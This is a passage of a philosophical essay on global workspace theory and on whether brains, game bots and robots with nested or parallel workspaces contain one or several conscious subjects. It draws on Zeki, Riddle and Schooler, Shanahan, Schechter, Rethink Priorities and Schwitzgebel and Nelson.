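The boundary between the bot's workspaces was a design choice, whereas Semir Zeki, who attributes experiences to the colour areas of the cortex, based his levels on evidence about the timing of vision. *Hierarchical consciousness* (Riddle and Schooler, 2024) summarises his scheme as several independent streams of consciousness at three levels near the top of the brain's hierarchy. The lowest level is micro-consciousness, the awareness of a single attribute such as colour or motion. The next is macro-consciousness, the awareness of attributes as belonging together, as when someone sees a red ball rolling. The highest is unified consciousness, a person's awareness of being the one who perceives.

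The argument for micro-consciousness starts from the premise that different areas of the visual brain specialise in different attributes and take different amounts of time to process them. A further premise is that to perceive an attribute is to be conscious of it. In *The Ferrier Lecture 1995 Behind the Seen*, Zeki (2005) argues that if people perceive colour before motion, they become conscious of the two at different times. In *The Visual Brain and Its Many Consciousnesses* (2008), he concludes that there are many visual micro-consciousnesses rather than a single visual consciousness, and that the brain binds attributes together after they have become conscious.

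To measure the delay, Moutoussis and Zeki showed people a pattern that switched between red and green and between upward and downward motion, and asked which colour went with which direction. The two attributes switched at the same rate, but the experimenters varied how far one lagged behind the other across trials. In another version, which Zeki's *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* also describes, the colour changed on one half of the screen and the motion on the other. If people perceived both attributes equally fast, their answers would match the pairs on the screen.

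*Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* (Moutoussis, 2012) reports that people paired each colour with the motion that had been on the screen about 100 milliseconds earlier. Zeki's *Area V5* puts the difference at about 80 milliseconds. In both accounts, people perceive colour before motion. The result was the same when the colour and motion belonged to different objects. People perceived orientation after colour but before motion, and the three measured differences were consistent with one another.

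A delay of this size matters only when the attributes change quickly. Suppose red always appears with upward motion and green with downward motion, and both switch every 500 milliseconds. If the viewer perceives motion 100 milliseconds late, each new colour initially appears with the old direction, and the pairing is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If they switch every five seconds, it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, and the viewer is unlikely to notice. Arnold and Clifford (2002) report in *Determinants of asynchronous processing in vision* that an experimenter has to delay the colour change to make the two changes look simultaneous.

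People might merely have a habit of answering in a certain way. *Asynchronous processing in vision* (2001) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by using an aftereffect. After someone watches a pattern rotate for a while, a stationary pattern seems to rotate the other way. If red went with one direction and green with the other, the direction of the illusion depends on the colour of the stationary pattern. The illusion therefore indicates which colours and directions the visual system paired, without anyone having to name them. The results were consistent with colour being processed faster than motion.

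The main objection, from Nishida and Johnston, is that an event may seem to happen at a different time from when the brain perceives it. On their account, the brain marks when changes occur in the world and then matches the markers. A colour change is defined by two moments, before and after, while a reversal of direction needs three, because motion is already a change of position. The brain may therefore match the wrong markers even if it perceives both attributes equally fast. As evidence, they found no difference in how quickly people reacted to colours and to motions, and people correctly judged which of the two had changed first. When the colour changed gradually and the position changed abruptly, the error went the other way.

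Moutoussis replies that judging which change came first relies on memory, while viewers can pair colour and motion as they watch. He also doubts that a separate timing mechanism could have access to every specialised area at once, since there is no evidence that these areas all send their results to one place. He is defending his own experiments, and he accepts that the reaction times remain a problem for his view. But most of the theories he reviews agree that people perceive colour and motion at different times.

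Even so, a difference in timing does not establish separate consciousnesses. A single workspace could receive the colour first and the motion 80 milliseconds later, just as a person may hear the first word of a sentence before the second. Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, found that people perceived some kinds of motion before others, although the same visual areas process them. If every such difference marked a separate micro-consciousness, one area would need several. The timing evidence supports Zeki's levels only if we add his premise that an area's activity can be conscious by itself, before anything else uses it, and workspace theorists deny that premise. Even if he is right, his levels of experience need not each have a workspace.

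### Observer windows

Justin Riddle and Jonathan Schooler extend the hierarchy in both directions. In their Nested Observer Windows model, an *observer window* is a part of the brain, limited in space and time, within which information comes together. Both a cortical region and a neuron inside it can be windows. They compare this to a mosaic in which every tile is itself a mosaic. Larger windows work more slowly than smaller ones.

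They define the windows and the links between them using electrical rhythms. A window should produce a bump in the brain's power spectrum, which plots the strength of its activity at each frequency f. The bump has the form

G = h exp( −(f − c)² / 2w² ),

where h is its height, w its width and c its central frequency. It rises above a background of L = b − log(fˣ), where b sets the level of the background and x how steeply it falls. Riddle and Schooler interpret c as the window's processing speed. A window with a bump at 10 cycles per second, or 10 hertz, would refresh its contents about ten times a second.

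*Synchrony* defines a single window. Its parts must rise and fall together, with no delay between them. For signals C and D from two parts, with averages μ_C and μ_D, the measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

r = Σ_t (C_t − μ_C)(D_t − μ_D) / √[ Σ_t (C_t − μ_C)² · Σ_t (D_t − μ_D)² ].

*Coherence* links two windows on the same level. Their rhythms line up temporarily, but with a delay, because a signal takes time to travel from one to the other. Let E_t and F_t be complex numbers that give the size and phase of each window's signal at time t. The measure is

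wPLI = | Σ_t Im( E_t · F̄_t ) |,

where F̄_t is the complex conjugate of F_t and Im picks out the imaginary part. The usual version of this index also divides by the total size of the imaginary parts, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Two signals that are exactly in step contribute nothing to the sum, so the measure ignores synchrony.

*Cross-frequency coupling* links a large, slow window to the smaller, faster ones inside it. According to the text of the paper, the phase θ of the slow window A is coupled to the amplitude M of the fast window B. The formula should therefore be

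PAC = | (1/N) Σ_t M_B(t) e^(iθ_A(t)) |,

where N is the number of time points. The printed version has the subscripts the other way round, with the amplitude of A and the phase of B.

An invented example uses four moments in one slow cycle, a quarter of a cycle apart. If the fast activity has an amplitude of 1 at all four, the formula's terms for opposite moments cancel, and the coupling is 0. If the amplitude is 3 at the first moment and 1 at the others, the terms add up to 2, and the coupling is 2/4, or 0.5, because the fast activity is stronger at one point in the slow cycle.

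Riddle and Schooler give the example of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. When an animal moves, fast activity in individual neurons represents the places it passes through, and a slower rhythm represents its path, which is a sequence of those places. They call the step from places to a path "abstracting" and attribute it to coupling between levels. "Binding" instead combines features into one detailed picture, such as a picture of a single place, through synchrony within a window.

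The levels influence each other only weakly, so each keeps some independence. A pianist decides to play a phrase without choosing every muscle movement. People also keep seeing an optical illusion after they learn that it is one, because the higher level has only limited influence on the lower level that produces the illusion.

Synchrony and coherence are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Suppose that two regions oscillate at 10 hertz and one follows the other by a twelfth of a cycle, or about 8 milliseconds. For pure sine waves, their correlation is a high 0.87. But the delay is not zero, so the regions are also coherent and, strictly speaking, are two windows in communication. Yet Riddle and Schooler accept a *nearly* zero delay within a single brain region, and they do not specify how small it must be. As with the threshold in Wallace's model, the number of windows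 depends on the cutoff we choose.

Zero delay between two parts also does not prove that they exchange information, since a third area could drive both at once. Riddle and Schooler partly address this by requiring a physical structure that produces the synchrony, such as a cell membrane or a column of parallel fibres. They also acknowledge that their electrical measures may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

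### A very slow workspace at the top

The largest window, the *apex*, spans the cortex and, according to Riddle and Schooler, functions as the global workspace. Cortical regions have rhythms of 1 to 50 hertz, and because the apex is much larger, it should be about ten times slower, at 0.1 to 1 hertz. Their best guess is 0.2 hertz, or one cycle every five seconds. They suggest that the apex may depend on the outermost layer of the cortex, which contains few cell bodies but many long-range connections. A slow window can combine many fast ones. For example, the apex could combine eight speech sounds, spaced 125 milliseconds apart, into one second of speech.

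A five-second cycle is very slow for a global workspace. The broadcasts that Baars and colleagues describe last a fifth of a second at most, and about nine of the simple decisions in Sigman and Dehaene's experiment would fit into one cycle. If the apex is the workspace, either its contents can change many times per cycle or the bottleneck in that experiment lies at a lower level. Riddle and Schooler seem to favour the first possibility. They say that a new cycle only makes a shift of attention more likely and does not start a new moment of experience. They add that people mistake the fast contents of their minds for the mind itself, which takes seconds to do its own work, such as deciding what to have for dinner.

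The physical evidence for the apex is also mixed. Some researchers have linked slow electrical activity to conscious perception and voluntary action, but this activity becomes stronger under anaesthesia, in deep sleep and during seizures. Riddle and Schooler follow other theorists in proposing that these states disrupt the coupling between the slow level and the cortex, although they cite evidence that some coupling survives. They also suggest that the apex remains conscious under anaesthesia, with abstract thoughts cut off from the outside world. If it does, we cannot tell from slow activity alone whether someone is aware of their surroundings.

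Some windows below the apex might qualify as workspaces. A cortical window takes in information from many smaller windows and can influence them, and attention selects among its inputs. But the formal definition of a window requires only synchrony and, like Wallace's definition of a giant component, doesn't require broadcast or competition for entry. A single neuron may meet this definition, but it would be a stretch to say that it contains a global workspace.

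### Three places for consciousness

Riddle and Schooler hold that ordinary human experience is at the apex, but they leave open whether other windows have experiences too, setting out three options.

On the *apex* view, only the highest-level workspace is conscious. The smaller workspaces inside it process information and may pursue goals of their own, but they have no subjective experience. This view fits workspace theories best.

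On the *emergent* view, every window above some threshold is conscious. The threshold might be a certain complexity of information, and it could fall at any level. In Zeki's scheme, for example, only the top three levels are conscious.

On the *panpsychic* view, every window is conscious, including those in neurons and perhaps proteins. Riddle and Schooler still do not consider every object conscious, because a window needs synchrony and probably a biological structure to maintain it. They allow, however, that simpler physical systems might have fleeting traces of experience.

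The apex view implies one conscious window per brain, the emergent view could imply hundreds if the threshold lies at the level of cortical regions, and the panpsychic view implies billions. The number of subjects may differ from the number of windows, because the apex takes in the contents of lower windows, and the experiences at different levels might or might not be unified.

Riddle and Schooler suggest deciding between the options by measuring how much information each level integrates. If four successive levels scored 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they would count the constant ratio in favour of the panpsychic view. If the top level scored 100,000 instead, the jump would favour the apex view. A jump lower down would favour the emergent view.

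This test assumes that consciousness begins where the pattern of integration changes, but a steadily growing quantity can also cross a threshold. If consciousness required a score of 50, the first set of scores would make the top two levels conscious and the bottom two unconscious, despite the constant ratio. A jump would show that the highest level works differently, but not that the difference matters for experience, which would need a separate argument. The other proposal is to give two suspected streams of consciousness in one person a demanding task each and look for interference instead.

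### What brain stimulation has tested

Riddle and Schooler say that experiments have confirmed a causal role for all three kinds of signal. Most passed weak alternating currents through the scalp. In one, a current that combined a slow theta rhythm (4 to 8 hertz) with a fast gamma rhythm (above 50 hertz) improved working memory more than either rhythm alone. In another, one combination of slow and fast rhythms engaged movement preparation, while a different combination engaged memory. This is good evidence that the relation between fast and slow rhythms affects what the brain does.

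Researchers tested the role of synchrony by applying rhythmic magnetic pulses to frontal and parietal areas while people held information in memory. Pulses that matched an area's own rhythm improved performance, and mismatched pulses disrupted it. These results support the claim that the rhythms affect memory, but not the stronger claim that synchrony with zero delay marks the boundary of a unit with its own point of view.

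The evidence for coherence is less straightforward. Several studies improved people's control of their thoughts and actions by applying theta currents to frontal and parietal cortex in phase, with no delay between them. In the model, zero delay indicates a single window, and communication between two windows requires a delay, so these currents may have imitated synchrony instead of coherence. An experiment with electrodes inside the brain comes closer to a test, because in-phase stimulation increased the delayed coherence between the two sites and working memory improved.

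None of these studies stimulated the brain at the proposed frequency of the apex. They also measured performance, which could improve whether or not the lower windows were conscious. Riddle and Schooler suggest a more direct experiment, which would disrupt synchrony only at the apex. They expect this to remove conscious experience but leave the cortical regions working, so the person would still respond to stimuli in a state like sleepwalking. They also predict that when a reader's mind wanders, the visual areas that still follow the words will lose their coupling to higher levels. Researchers could test this with existing recording methods. If the coupling persisted, that would count against the model's account of how levels communicate.

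### Complexes of integrated information

Another theory with levels combines global workspace theory with its rival, integrated information theory. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (Safron, 2022) treats both modules and workspaces as *complexes*, groups of elements whose information is integrated. Modules and workspaces are then the same kind of thing at different sizes, and in each, the brain selects among competing interpretations of its input.

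Safron proposes that synchrony creates these complexes and then makes it easier for their members to exchange information. He illustrates this with a person pouring a cup of tea. Small complexes near the primary sensory areas, synchronised at beta frequencies (roughly 15 to 30 hertz), estimate simple features such as edges. Somewhat larger ones, which take longer to form, combine the features into objects such as the cup. Even larger complexes, synchronised at frequencies as low as the alpha rhythm (around 10 hertz), arrange the objects in a visual field. This last stage centres on the precuneus, a region at the back of the brain near the midline, which Safron describes as a shared latent workspace. A similar hierarchy in the parietal cortex may produce the sense of the body in space.

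He places visual consciousness at the third stage. The smaller complexes also integrate information, but he does not think integration or broadcast is enough for experience. A system must also combine its information into a model of a world that is coherent in space, time and causation, and use that model to control a body. An edge detector has no such model. Integrated information theory also rules out experiences in complexes nested inside a conscious one, but for a different reason. Riddle and Schooler explain that, under this theory, the network with the most integrated information is conscious and excludes all the others.

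On Safron's view, the frontal lobes are probably necessary for thinking about an experience and reporting it, while the back of the brain is sufficient for having it. A frontal workspace could therefore stop working without ending the experience, which Dehaene's theory would not allow. Safron agrees with Riddle and Schooler that larger, slower groups combine the work of smaller, faster ones, but places visual consciousness at a level about fifty times faster than their 0.2-hertz apex. Safron's paper is a theoretical proposal based on existing findings and offers no new experiment to decide between the two theories.

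### Nested contents in a single workspace

A workspace can have a complicated hierarchy inside it and still be the only one. Ishant (2026), in *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)*, represents a mind's current thoughts as a graph, a set of nodes joined by labelled links such as "causes" or "is part of". Each node is a pair,

v = (c_v, P_v),

where c_v is a label and P_v is what the node contains. The contents may be a word, an image or another whole graph, whose nodes may contain further graphs. Long-term knowledge is stored in a separate graph. Working memory has a limited capacity, with at most C_V nodes and C_E links at any time, and the global workspace is the most active part of it, available for coordinating everything else.

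Suppose the woman waiting for her taxi can hold five nodes in working memory, and they are the horn, the car, the driver, her book and her coat. If she combines the first three into one node, "my taxi is here", she has three nodes and room for two more. In general, combining k nodes frees k − 1 places. The new node still contains the horn, the car and the driver, so her thought has more structure than before. But she has not gained a second workspace, because modules do not compete to write to the graph inside the taxi node, and that graph does not broadcast anything of its own. NEST is so far a formal language for comparing theories, and Ishant reports no simulations or data.

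The modules can also be nested when there is only one workspace. *From Neuronal Packets to Thoughtseeds* (Kavi, Zamora Lopez and Friedman, 2024) describes groups of neurons inside larger groups, each with a statistical boundary that separates its internal states from its surroundings. The larger groups give rise to "thoughtseeds", units that each represent a concept or percept. Competition for consciousness happens only at the top level, where thoughtseeds compete for one global workspace and the winner determines what the person is conscious of.

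CC-Bot2 has both nested contents and nested workspaces. Its "enemy attacking" percept combines simpler percepts, such as "being damaged", so its contents are nested. Its workspaces would be nested even if every percept were a single number, because the physical processors compete and share results among themselves before anything reaches the mission layer.

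## One subject for the whole, or one for each workspace

Suppose that global workspace theory is true, that it applies to machines, and that the game bot CC-Bot2 is complex enough to be conscious. Baars developed the theory for minds with a single workspace, and people who accept it can argue that CC-Bot2 has one subject or two. Counting one seems natural, since there is one bot and its higher workspace handles the goals. But modules also compete for the lower workspace and use what it broadcasts, and it is not obvious why its contents should be less conscious than those of the higher one.

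### Two arguments from the same theory

Workspace theorists have usually stated their view in a way that favours one subject. In *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2005) holds that information is conscious only when the workspace broadcasts it to all the specialist processes, and that processing confined to a few of them is unconscious. Riddle and Schooler also put unified consciousness at the top of their hierarchy, though they leave open whether lower windows have experiences too.

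1. A content is conscious only if a workspace broadcasts it to the system as a whole.
2. In a system with several workspaces, only the widest one broadcasts to the system as a whole.
3. So the contents of the narrower workspaces are unconscious unless they also enter the widest one.
4. Contents that one workspace broadcasts at the same time belong to one unified experience.
5. So the system contains one subject.

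The argument for several subjects starts from what a workspace does rather than how far it reaches. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, suggests that some of the brain's subprocesses may be complex and independent enough to count as little minds. The same reasoning could apply to each workspace in a system with several.

1. If modules compete for a limited store, and the store broadcasts the winning content back to them, that content is conscious.
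2. Whatever is enough for consciousness in a system on its own is still enough when that system is part of a larger one.
3. In a system with several workspaces, each one broadcasts to its own modules in this way.
4. So every workspace has conscious contents.
5. Contents that no single workspace makes available together do not belong to one unified experience.
6. So there is one subject for each workspace.

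Both arguments tie the unity of experience to what a workspace makes available together. Shanahan defends this link because he thinks it makes no sense to say that a workspace broadcasts A and broadcasts B but not the two together. The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers disagree, citing an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four characters and then told them which row to report. They got about 3.3 of the four right, whichever row he chose, so about ten of the twelve must have been available for a moment. When he asked for all twelve, they managed only 4.5. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that people experienced the whole array and had access to each row, but did not have access to all the rows together.

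Shanahan replies that this treats two moments as one. When the array appears, the workspace may broadcast its layout and a few details, while an unconscious visual buffer stores the rest. The request for a row then brings that row into the workspace, and the other rows fade before it has been reported. This plausibly explains the results but doesn't show that Bayne and Chalmers are wrong about what people experienced. If they are right, experiences can be unified without being available together, and two workspaces could both contribute to one subject's experience. That possibility is a bigger problem for the second argument, which uses the lack of joint availability to tell subjects apart.

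### What "global" is measured against

The first argument defines a workspace's reach relative to the whole system, while the second defines it relative to the modules the workspace serves. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a system with seven downstream processes in two clusters, one of three and one of four. A workspace serving only the smaller cluster reaches 43 per cent of the system, and one serving only the larger reaches 57 per cent. If a global workspace must reach more than half of the system, only the larger cluster has one, though the clusters differ by a single process.

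Requiring a workspace to reach more than half of the processes guarantees a single global workspace only if workspaces never share processes. Two workspaces that each reach five of the seven processes have at least three in common, and both pass the test. Even requiring a workspace to reach every process doesn't guarantee it, because an engineer could connect two separate stores to all seven. Baars and colleagues would reply that two global broadcasts interfere with each other. That may be true of the cortex, but an engineer could avoid the interference by giving every process two separate inputs. The claim that only one workspace can be global is therefore an extra assumption about how the system works and does not follow from the meaning of "global".

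Anyone who measures reach against the whole system also has to say where the system ends. Shanahan describes a rural community whose members phone their local radio station with news, and the station chooses what to broadcast to everyone. He accepts that the community and the station together form a workspace architecture, in a sense. If they also form the relevant system, the workspace in each listener's brain reaches only a small part of it, and the first argument implies that the listeners are unconscious. Nobody believes this, so a defender of the first argument needs a reason to count each listener, but not the community, as a system.

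Measuring reach against the modules served has the opposite problem, because every store reaches all the modules it serves, so even a slot shared by two tiny processes would pass. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, only an "ambitious" interpretation of the theory treats competition and broadcast as evidence of consciousness wherever they occur. Dehaene and his colleagues wrote in 1998 that their simple model was not meant to describe a conscious workspace exhaustively, and they left open what else might be needed. The second argument therefore starts from a stronger claim than theirs.

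Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest excluding trivial cases by asking what consciousness is useful for, rather than by setting a minimum number of modules. On their reading of Baars, consciousness helps a system pick out important information, form a coherent picture of the world, coordinate its modules and correct its mistakes. They think a workspace can do these jobs only if strong inputs can force their way in, it directs attention itself, and it processes its contents instead of merely passing them on. A slot shared by two simple processes would not meet these conditions. CC-Bot2's lower workspace is harder to judge, because its processors compete and combine percepts, but much of its attention is supplied by the layer above.

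The same approach also gives the one-subject side its best reason for considering the whole system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dehaene and colleagues' remark that an organism cannot stick with several interpretations of its situation, because it has to act. If a workspace settles on an interpretation for only half of the modules, the organism remains undecided. In a nested system, the highest workspace can do so for all of them. But in the delivery robot, whose two parallel workspaces share no modules, neither workspace can. By the first argument, that robot would have no conscious contents and no subject, so the one-subject position implies one subject in some systems and none in others.

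### Building a larger workspace around a smaller one

If the first argument is right, putting a conscious module into a larger machine could end the module's experiences. This could happen to the vision module that an engineer runs alone and then puts back. It could also happen if the builders of the two-armed robot finish one arm first, with a workspace good enough for consciousness, and then attach it to the body.

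It is hard to say when the contents that stay in the arm would stop being conscious. The builders could attach the cable but leave it switched off, so that nothing in the arm changed. They could also switch it on but let signals travel only upwards, and the arm would still work as before. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a related case, in which a conscious system gains extra connections that are sometimes inactive, and find it incredible that installing the last one would end the system's consciousness. Anyone who thinks the contents in the arm would stop being conscious at either step must hold that the arm's experiences depend on equipment that has no effect on it.

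Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment makes a similar point with people. He imagined giving each of China's billion inhabitants a two-way radio and having them control an artificial body together, with each person doing the job of one small part of a mind. If functionalism is true, and mental states depend only on their roles in a system, the whole system would be conscious while it ran. The people would surely stay conscious too. Block considered a conscious nation absurd and took the case as an objection to functionalism. Schwitzgebel accepts something close to it, arguing in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that a materialist who grants consciousness to rabbits and strangely built aliens should also grant it to groups whose members are spread out in space.

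Philosophers and scientists can avoid this result by adding a rule against nesting, such as the exclusion principle of integrated information theory. Under this principle, the group of elements with the most integrated information excludes any group that overlaps with it. Suppose that each arm of the robot scores 10, the whole robot scores 8, and no other group scores higher. The arms are then two subjects, and the robot as a whole is not conscious. If the builders improve the connections until the whole scores 11, the robot becomes one subject and the arms stop being conscious.

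This rule therefore does not always favour the larger system. If a workspace theorist borrowed it to defend a count of one, it might rule out the highest workspace and keep the two below it. The count also changes suddenly when the whole's score passes 10, however small the improvement. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that the theory draws implausibly sharp lines, since a tiny difference in structure can make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of subjects. A theorist could instead adopt a rule that the workspace with the widest reach always excludes the others. But global workspace theory offers no independent reason for such a rule, and without one the rule only restates the conclusion.

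Perhaps the arm's experiences would become part of a larger experience, rather than ending or staying separate. In *Combining Minds*, Luke Roelofs asks why we readily accept that a whole gets its physical properties from its parts but resist the same idea about consciousness. If everything in the arm's workspace were experienced together with everything in the highest one, they would form a single maximal bundle, and the robot would be one subject with no experience lost. But in this robot, only winning contents go up. A losing content might be experienced together with the winner in the arm but not with the contents the winner joins above, which is one reason to think the number of subjects can be indefinite.

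Even if the arm's workspace remains conscious, it may not be a separate subject. Gottlieb and Fischer discuss the *duplication principle*, that if something is sufficient for conscious experience, so is an exact internal duplicate of it. People who have had a cerebral hemisphere surgically removed are still conscious. Someone with both hemispheres contains two near-copies of such a patient, one without the left hemisphere and one without the right, so each should be sufficient for experience. But the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, whose reasoning they set out, points out that the two may interact so closely that they support a single subject.

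The same caution applies to workspaces. The delivery robot is the best case for two subjects, because its workspaces share no modules and could exchange very little. The two-armed robot's arms constantly send contents upwards, so the fact that each could be conscious alone is much weaker evidence of how many subjects there are when they work together.

### One body, two workspaces

Shanahan accepts global workspace theory but thinks a workspace makes a subject only if it controls a body in one place. In his view, any workspace also needs messages that every specialist receiving them can interpret, and specialists that share a purpose, since otherwise there would be no standard for deciding which message to broadcast.

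It is hard to send clear messages without a shared body. A caller who reports an accident to the radio station has to name the road, because her listeners are somewhere else and can't tell what "this car" or "over there" refers to. The specialists in an animal's brain can skip such descriptions, because they all rely on senses attached to the same body. Shanahan compares their messages to the signal that regulates a shower, which can mean "too hot" without specifying which water or what time. If a cat walks into a room and catches someone's eye, any process in that person's brain can send a message about the cat without identifying it among all the objects in the world.

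From this he derives a chain of unities. An animal's body occupies one connected region of space, so its senses take in the world from one place. The specialists all use those senses and control that body, so they share the purpose of keeping it safe and well. The contents of the workspace therefore concern one situation seen from one point of view, and Shanahan says this results in an experiencing subject. Such a subject needs no life story, so newborn babies and people with severe amnesia qualify. A being with scattered bodies and sense organs does not qualify, although the philosopher Thomas Metzinger allows that it could have experiences. Shanahan argues that people who use remote cameras are not an exception, because they already have a point of view centred on their own bodies.

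This lets the one-subject side say where a system ends. The radio listeners do not share a body, so they are separate systems, however much news they share. But the argument helps less with a system that has one body and two workspaces.

The delivery robot has a single body that carries all its sensors, and every module helps keep it upright and deliver its parcel. The shared body gives the modules one location and one purpose, but it does not merge their workspaces. One workspace can represent a slippery step while the other represents a shouted warning. Both contents concern what is happening here and now, yet no module has access to both. Shanahan's argument holds until its last step, from a shared purpose to a single sequence of contents, which works only if the robot already has just one workspace.

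Shanahan requires broadcast to the entire set of specialists, which, taken literally, means this robot has no subject. If each workspace only has to reach its own modules, both workspaces qualify, because they meet his other conditions, and the robot contains two subjects with the same location and goals. The view that it contains one subject has the least support, because the robot has one body but its contents lack the unity that Shanahan thinks completes a subject.

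A shared body puts pressure on the workspaces to cooperate. If the route-planning workspace decides to go forward while the leg workspace decides to step back from an edge, the robot cannot do both. A simple rule could give the leg workspace priority without any exchange of reasons. Harder conflicts would require each workspace to use the other's information, and the more they exchanged, the closer they would come to being a single workspace. Animals may have a single workspace partly for this reason, but it doesn't follow that every embodied machine must.

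The opposite case, with one workspace and two bodies, tests whether a body is necessary. Suppose one workspace controls two small flying robots, and every message is labelled with the robot it concerns. By Shanahan's argument, this system is not a subject. If the robots then lock together in mid-air, they have one body, and a subject could come into existence even though the modules and most of the messages stay the same. Shanahan could reply that "here" now refers to one place, so the messages no longer need their labels. But the software might go on using the labels, and it seems strange that removing them should matter so much. A single point of view may usually come from having a single body, but experience may not require one.

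### Two minds in one person

The number of bodies might determine the number of persons without determining the number of subjects. Schechter defends this distinction in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018), a book about patients who had the main connection between their brain hemispheres cut to treat severe epilepsy. She argues that each patient has two streams of consciousness and therefore contains two subjects. On her view, each patient also has two minds and two centres of agency, and so contains two thinkers and two agents, but is only one person. She acknowledges that many people find this duality incredible, and that even videos of the patients at their most divided do not seem to show two minds.

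Schechter counts one person because the two thinkers cannot tell themselves apart. People normally distinguish themselves from others through their bodies, since each person feels only one body from the inside and can move only one directly by intending to. The two thinkers in a split-brain patient share almost all of a body, so neither has private knowledge of it or sole control over it. Schechter suggests that each could work out in theory that it had a companion, but neither could tell in the immediate way that people ordinarily do. A person must also be able to think of herself as the object of someone else's thoughts, which is why people behave differently when they believe that someone is watching. The two thinkers cannot do this with each other, so neither can feel shy in front of the other.

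People often tell her that they would notice if a second thinker shared their body, and she asks how. Each thinker would find that its body sometimes did things it had not intended, but this happens to everyone. People with addictions may quit, relapse and quit again within hours, and they conclude that something is wrong with them, not that someone else shares their body.

If Schechter is right, a robot's saying "I" about everything its body does doesn't show that it is a single subject. When the delivery robot's leg workspace prevents a fall, the speech module in the other workspace might report "I nearly slipped". Whether the robot contains one person is a separate question that depends on how much of the body the workspaces share. At present, only one workspace receives signals from the balance sensors, and only the other can speak. Each therefore has some information and control that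 the other lacks, which could give it grounds for telling itself apart from the other if it could think about itself. If the builders connected every sensor and motor to both workspaces, those grounds would disappear. The robot would then more plausibly be one person, though it would still have two workspaces and perhaps two subjects.

The number of minds might also change. In a review of Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, Godfrey-Smith is convinced that split-brain patients probably have two minds some of the time, but he thinks Schechter pays too little attention to the possibility that they switch between one and two. He argues that a mind could come into being suddenly if it is roughly a pattern of activity. One difficulty is that the hemispheres remain physically divided in everyday life, so a single pattern would seem to have to run partly through things outside the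 body. A robot need not face this difficulty, because its builders can open and close a channel between its workspaces. If each workspace has one subject, and an open channel merges the workspaces, then closing the channel creates a subject and reopening it removes one.

### Conscious subsystems and the sum of welfare

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, has assessed whether ordinary brains contain extra subjects. The *conscious subsystems hypothesis* is the claim that parts of a brain have experiences inaccessible to the subject who speaks and reports. The argument for it is that some of these parts would be conscious if they operated alone, and that being inside a larger conscious system would not change that. This is essentially the argument for one subject per workspace, applied to neurons. The researchers also assume, without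 endorsing it, that experiences inaccessible to one another belong to different subjects.

The number of subjects matters because each one might suffer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken brain about 220 million. If every 220 million neurons supported one subject, a human brain would contain about 400 subjects and a chicken brain one. If all the subjects in a brain felt pain whenever the person or animal did, a human's pain would involve about 400 times as much suffering as a similar pain in a chicken.

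The hypothesis could affect decisions even if it is probably false. Suppose someone gives each of the two premises a probability of 20 per cent, so that there is a 4 per cent chance of 400 subjects and a 96 per cent chance of one. The expected number is then

0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17.

The number of possible subjects grows quickly as the subsystems get smaller. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has enough neurons for 8.6 million groups of 10,000. If the premises and the claim that such small groups are conscious each have a 5 per cent probability, the expected number of subjects in a human brain is about 1,076.

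Rethink Priorities nevertheless considers the hypothesis very unlikely and advises against acting on it. One reason is that experiments may establish a correlation between the brain broadcasting some content and the person reporting an experience of it, but only in systems that can report their experiences. It does not follow that broadcast produces experience in a part of the brain that cannot report anything. That conclusion requires treating global workspace theory as an explanation of consciousness, which is a much more controversial claim.

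The other reason is that a subsystem can have enough neurons without having the right organisation. A fruit fly's brain has about 200,000 neurons, which evolved to keep a fly alive. A group of the same size in a human brain evolved to contribute a little to a much larger system, and there is no reason to expect it to work like a fly's brain. Some functions that may be needed for consciousness, such as selective attention, probably do not occur thousands of times in one brain. The extra neurons are more likely to provide sharper perception or finer categories.

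The warning about correlations also applies to machines, but it does not favour either way of counting, because human reports cannot establish even that a robot has one subject. The point about organisation is much weaker when applied to machines, because an engineer could build one complete workspace, with its own attention system and links to sensors and motors, and then install an exact copy beside it. Rethink Priorities' low probability for extra subjects in brains therefore cannot simply be applied to a robot designed with two workspaces.

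The hypothesis also doesn't clearly favour spending money on people over animals. If human brains contain extra subjects, chicken brains probably do too. The researchers cite estimates, which they did not check in detail, that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if chicken and human welfare count equally. Giving human welfare 400 times as much weight would not reverse that. Theories that imply millions of subjects in a human brain also make it more likely that insects are conscious, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. But subsystems might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, in which case their number would make no difference to welfare as these calculations measure it.

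Nested workspaces add the problem that subjects may overlap. Suppose the two-armed robot damages its left hand, and a pain-like signal wins access to the arm's workspace and then to the whole-body workspace. If only the widest workspace is conscious, there is at most one pain. If both are conscious, there may be two pains, or one pain that two subjects share. Rethink Priorities avoided this problem in its calculations by assuming that subsystems do not overlap. Anyone making such calculations for the robot would have to decide whether to count the same damage once or twice.

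## The view that the number of subjects can be indefinite

When the two-armed robot's pain-like signal reaches both workspaces, the arm's workspace may also contain the feel of a door handle, and the whole-body workspace may also contain a sound, while no workspace contains both the feel of the handle and the sound. Counting one subject ignores this separation, but counting two seems to count the pain twice.

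Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of subjects in such cases may be indeterminate, or best described by something other than a whole number. They do not insist that there are fractions of a subject. They assume that people are conscious because of something about the complex structure of their bodies and brains, and point out that complex structures usually allow in-between cases. If every vertebrate has exactly one subject, that may be an accident of how vertebrates are built.

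### Seven modules and four audiences

Schwitzgebel and Nelson use two clusters of modules, A1 to A3 and B1 to B4, to illustrate the difficulty of counting subjects in a workspace system. Some contents reach all seven modules, some reach only the A cluster, some only the B cluster, and some only A1 and B3.
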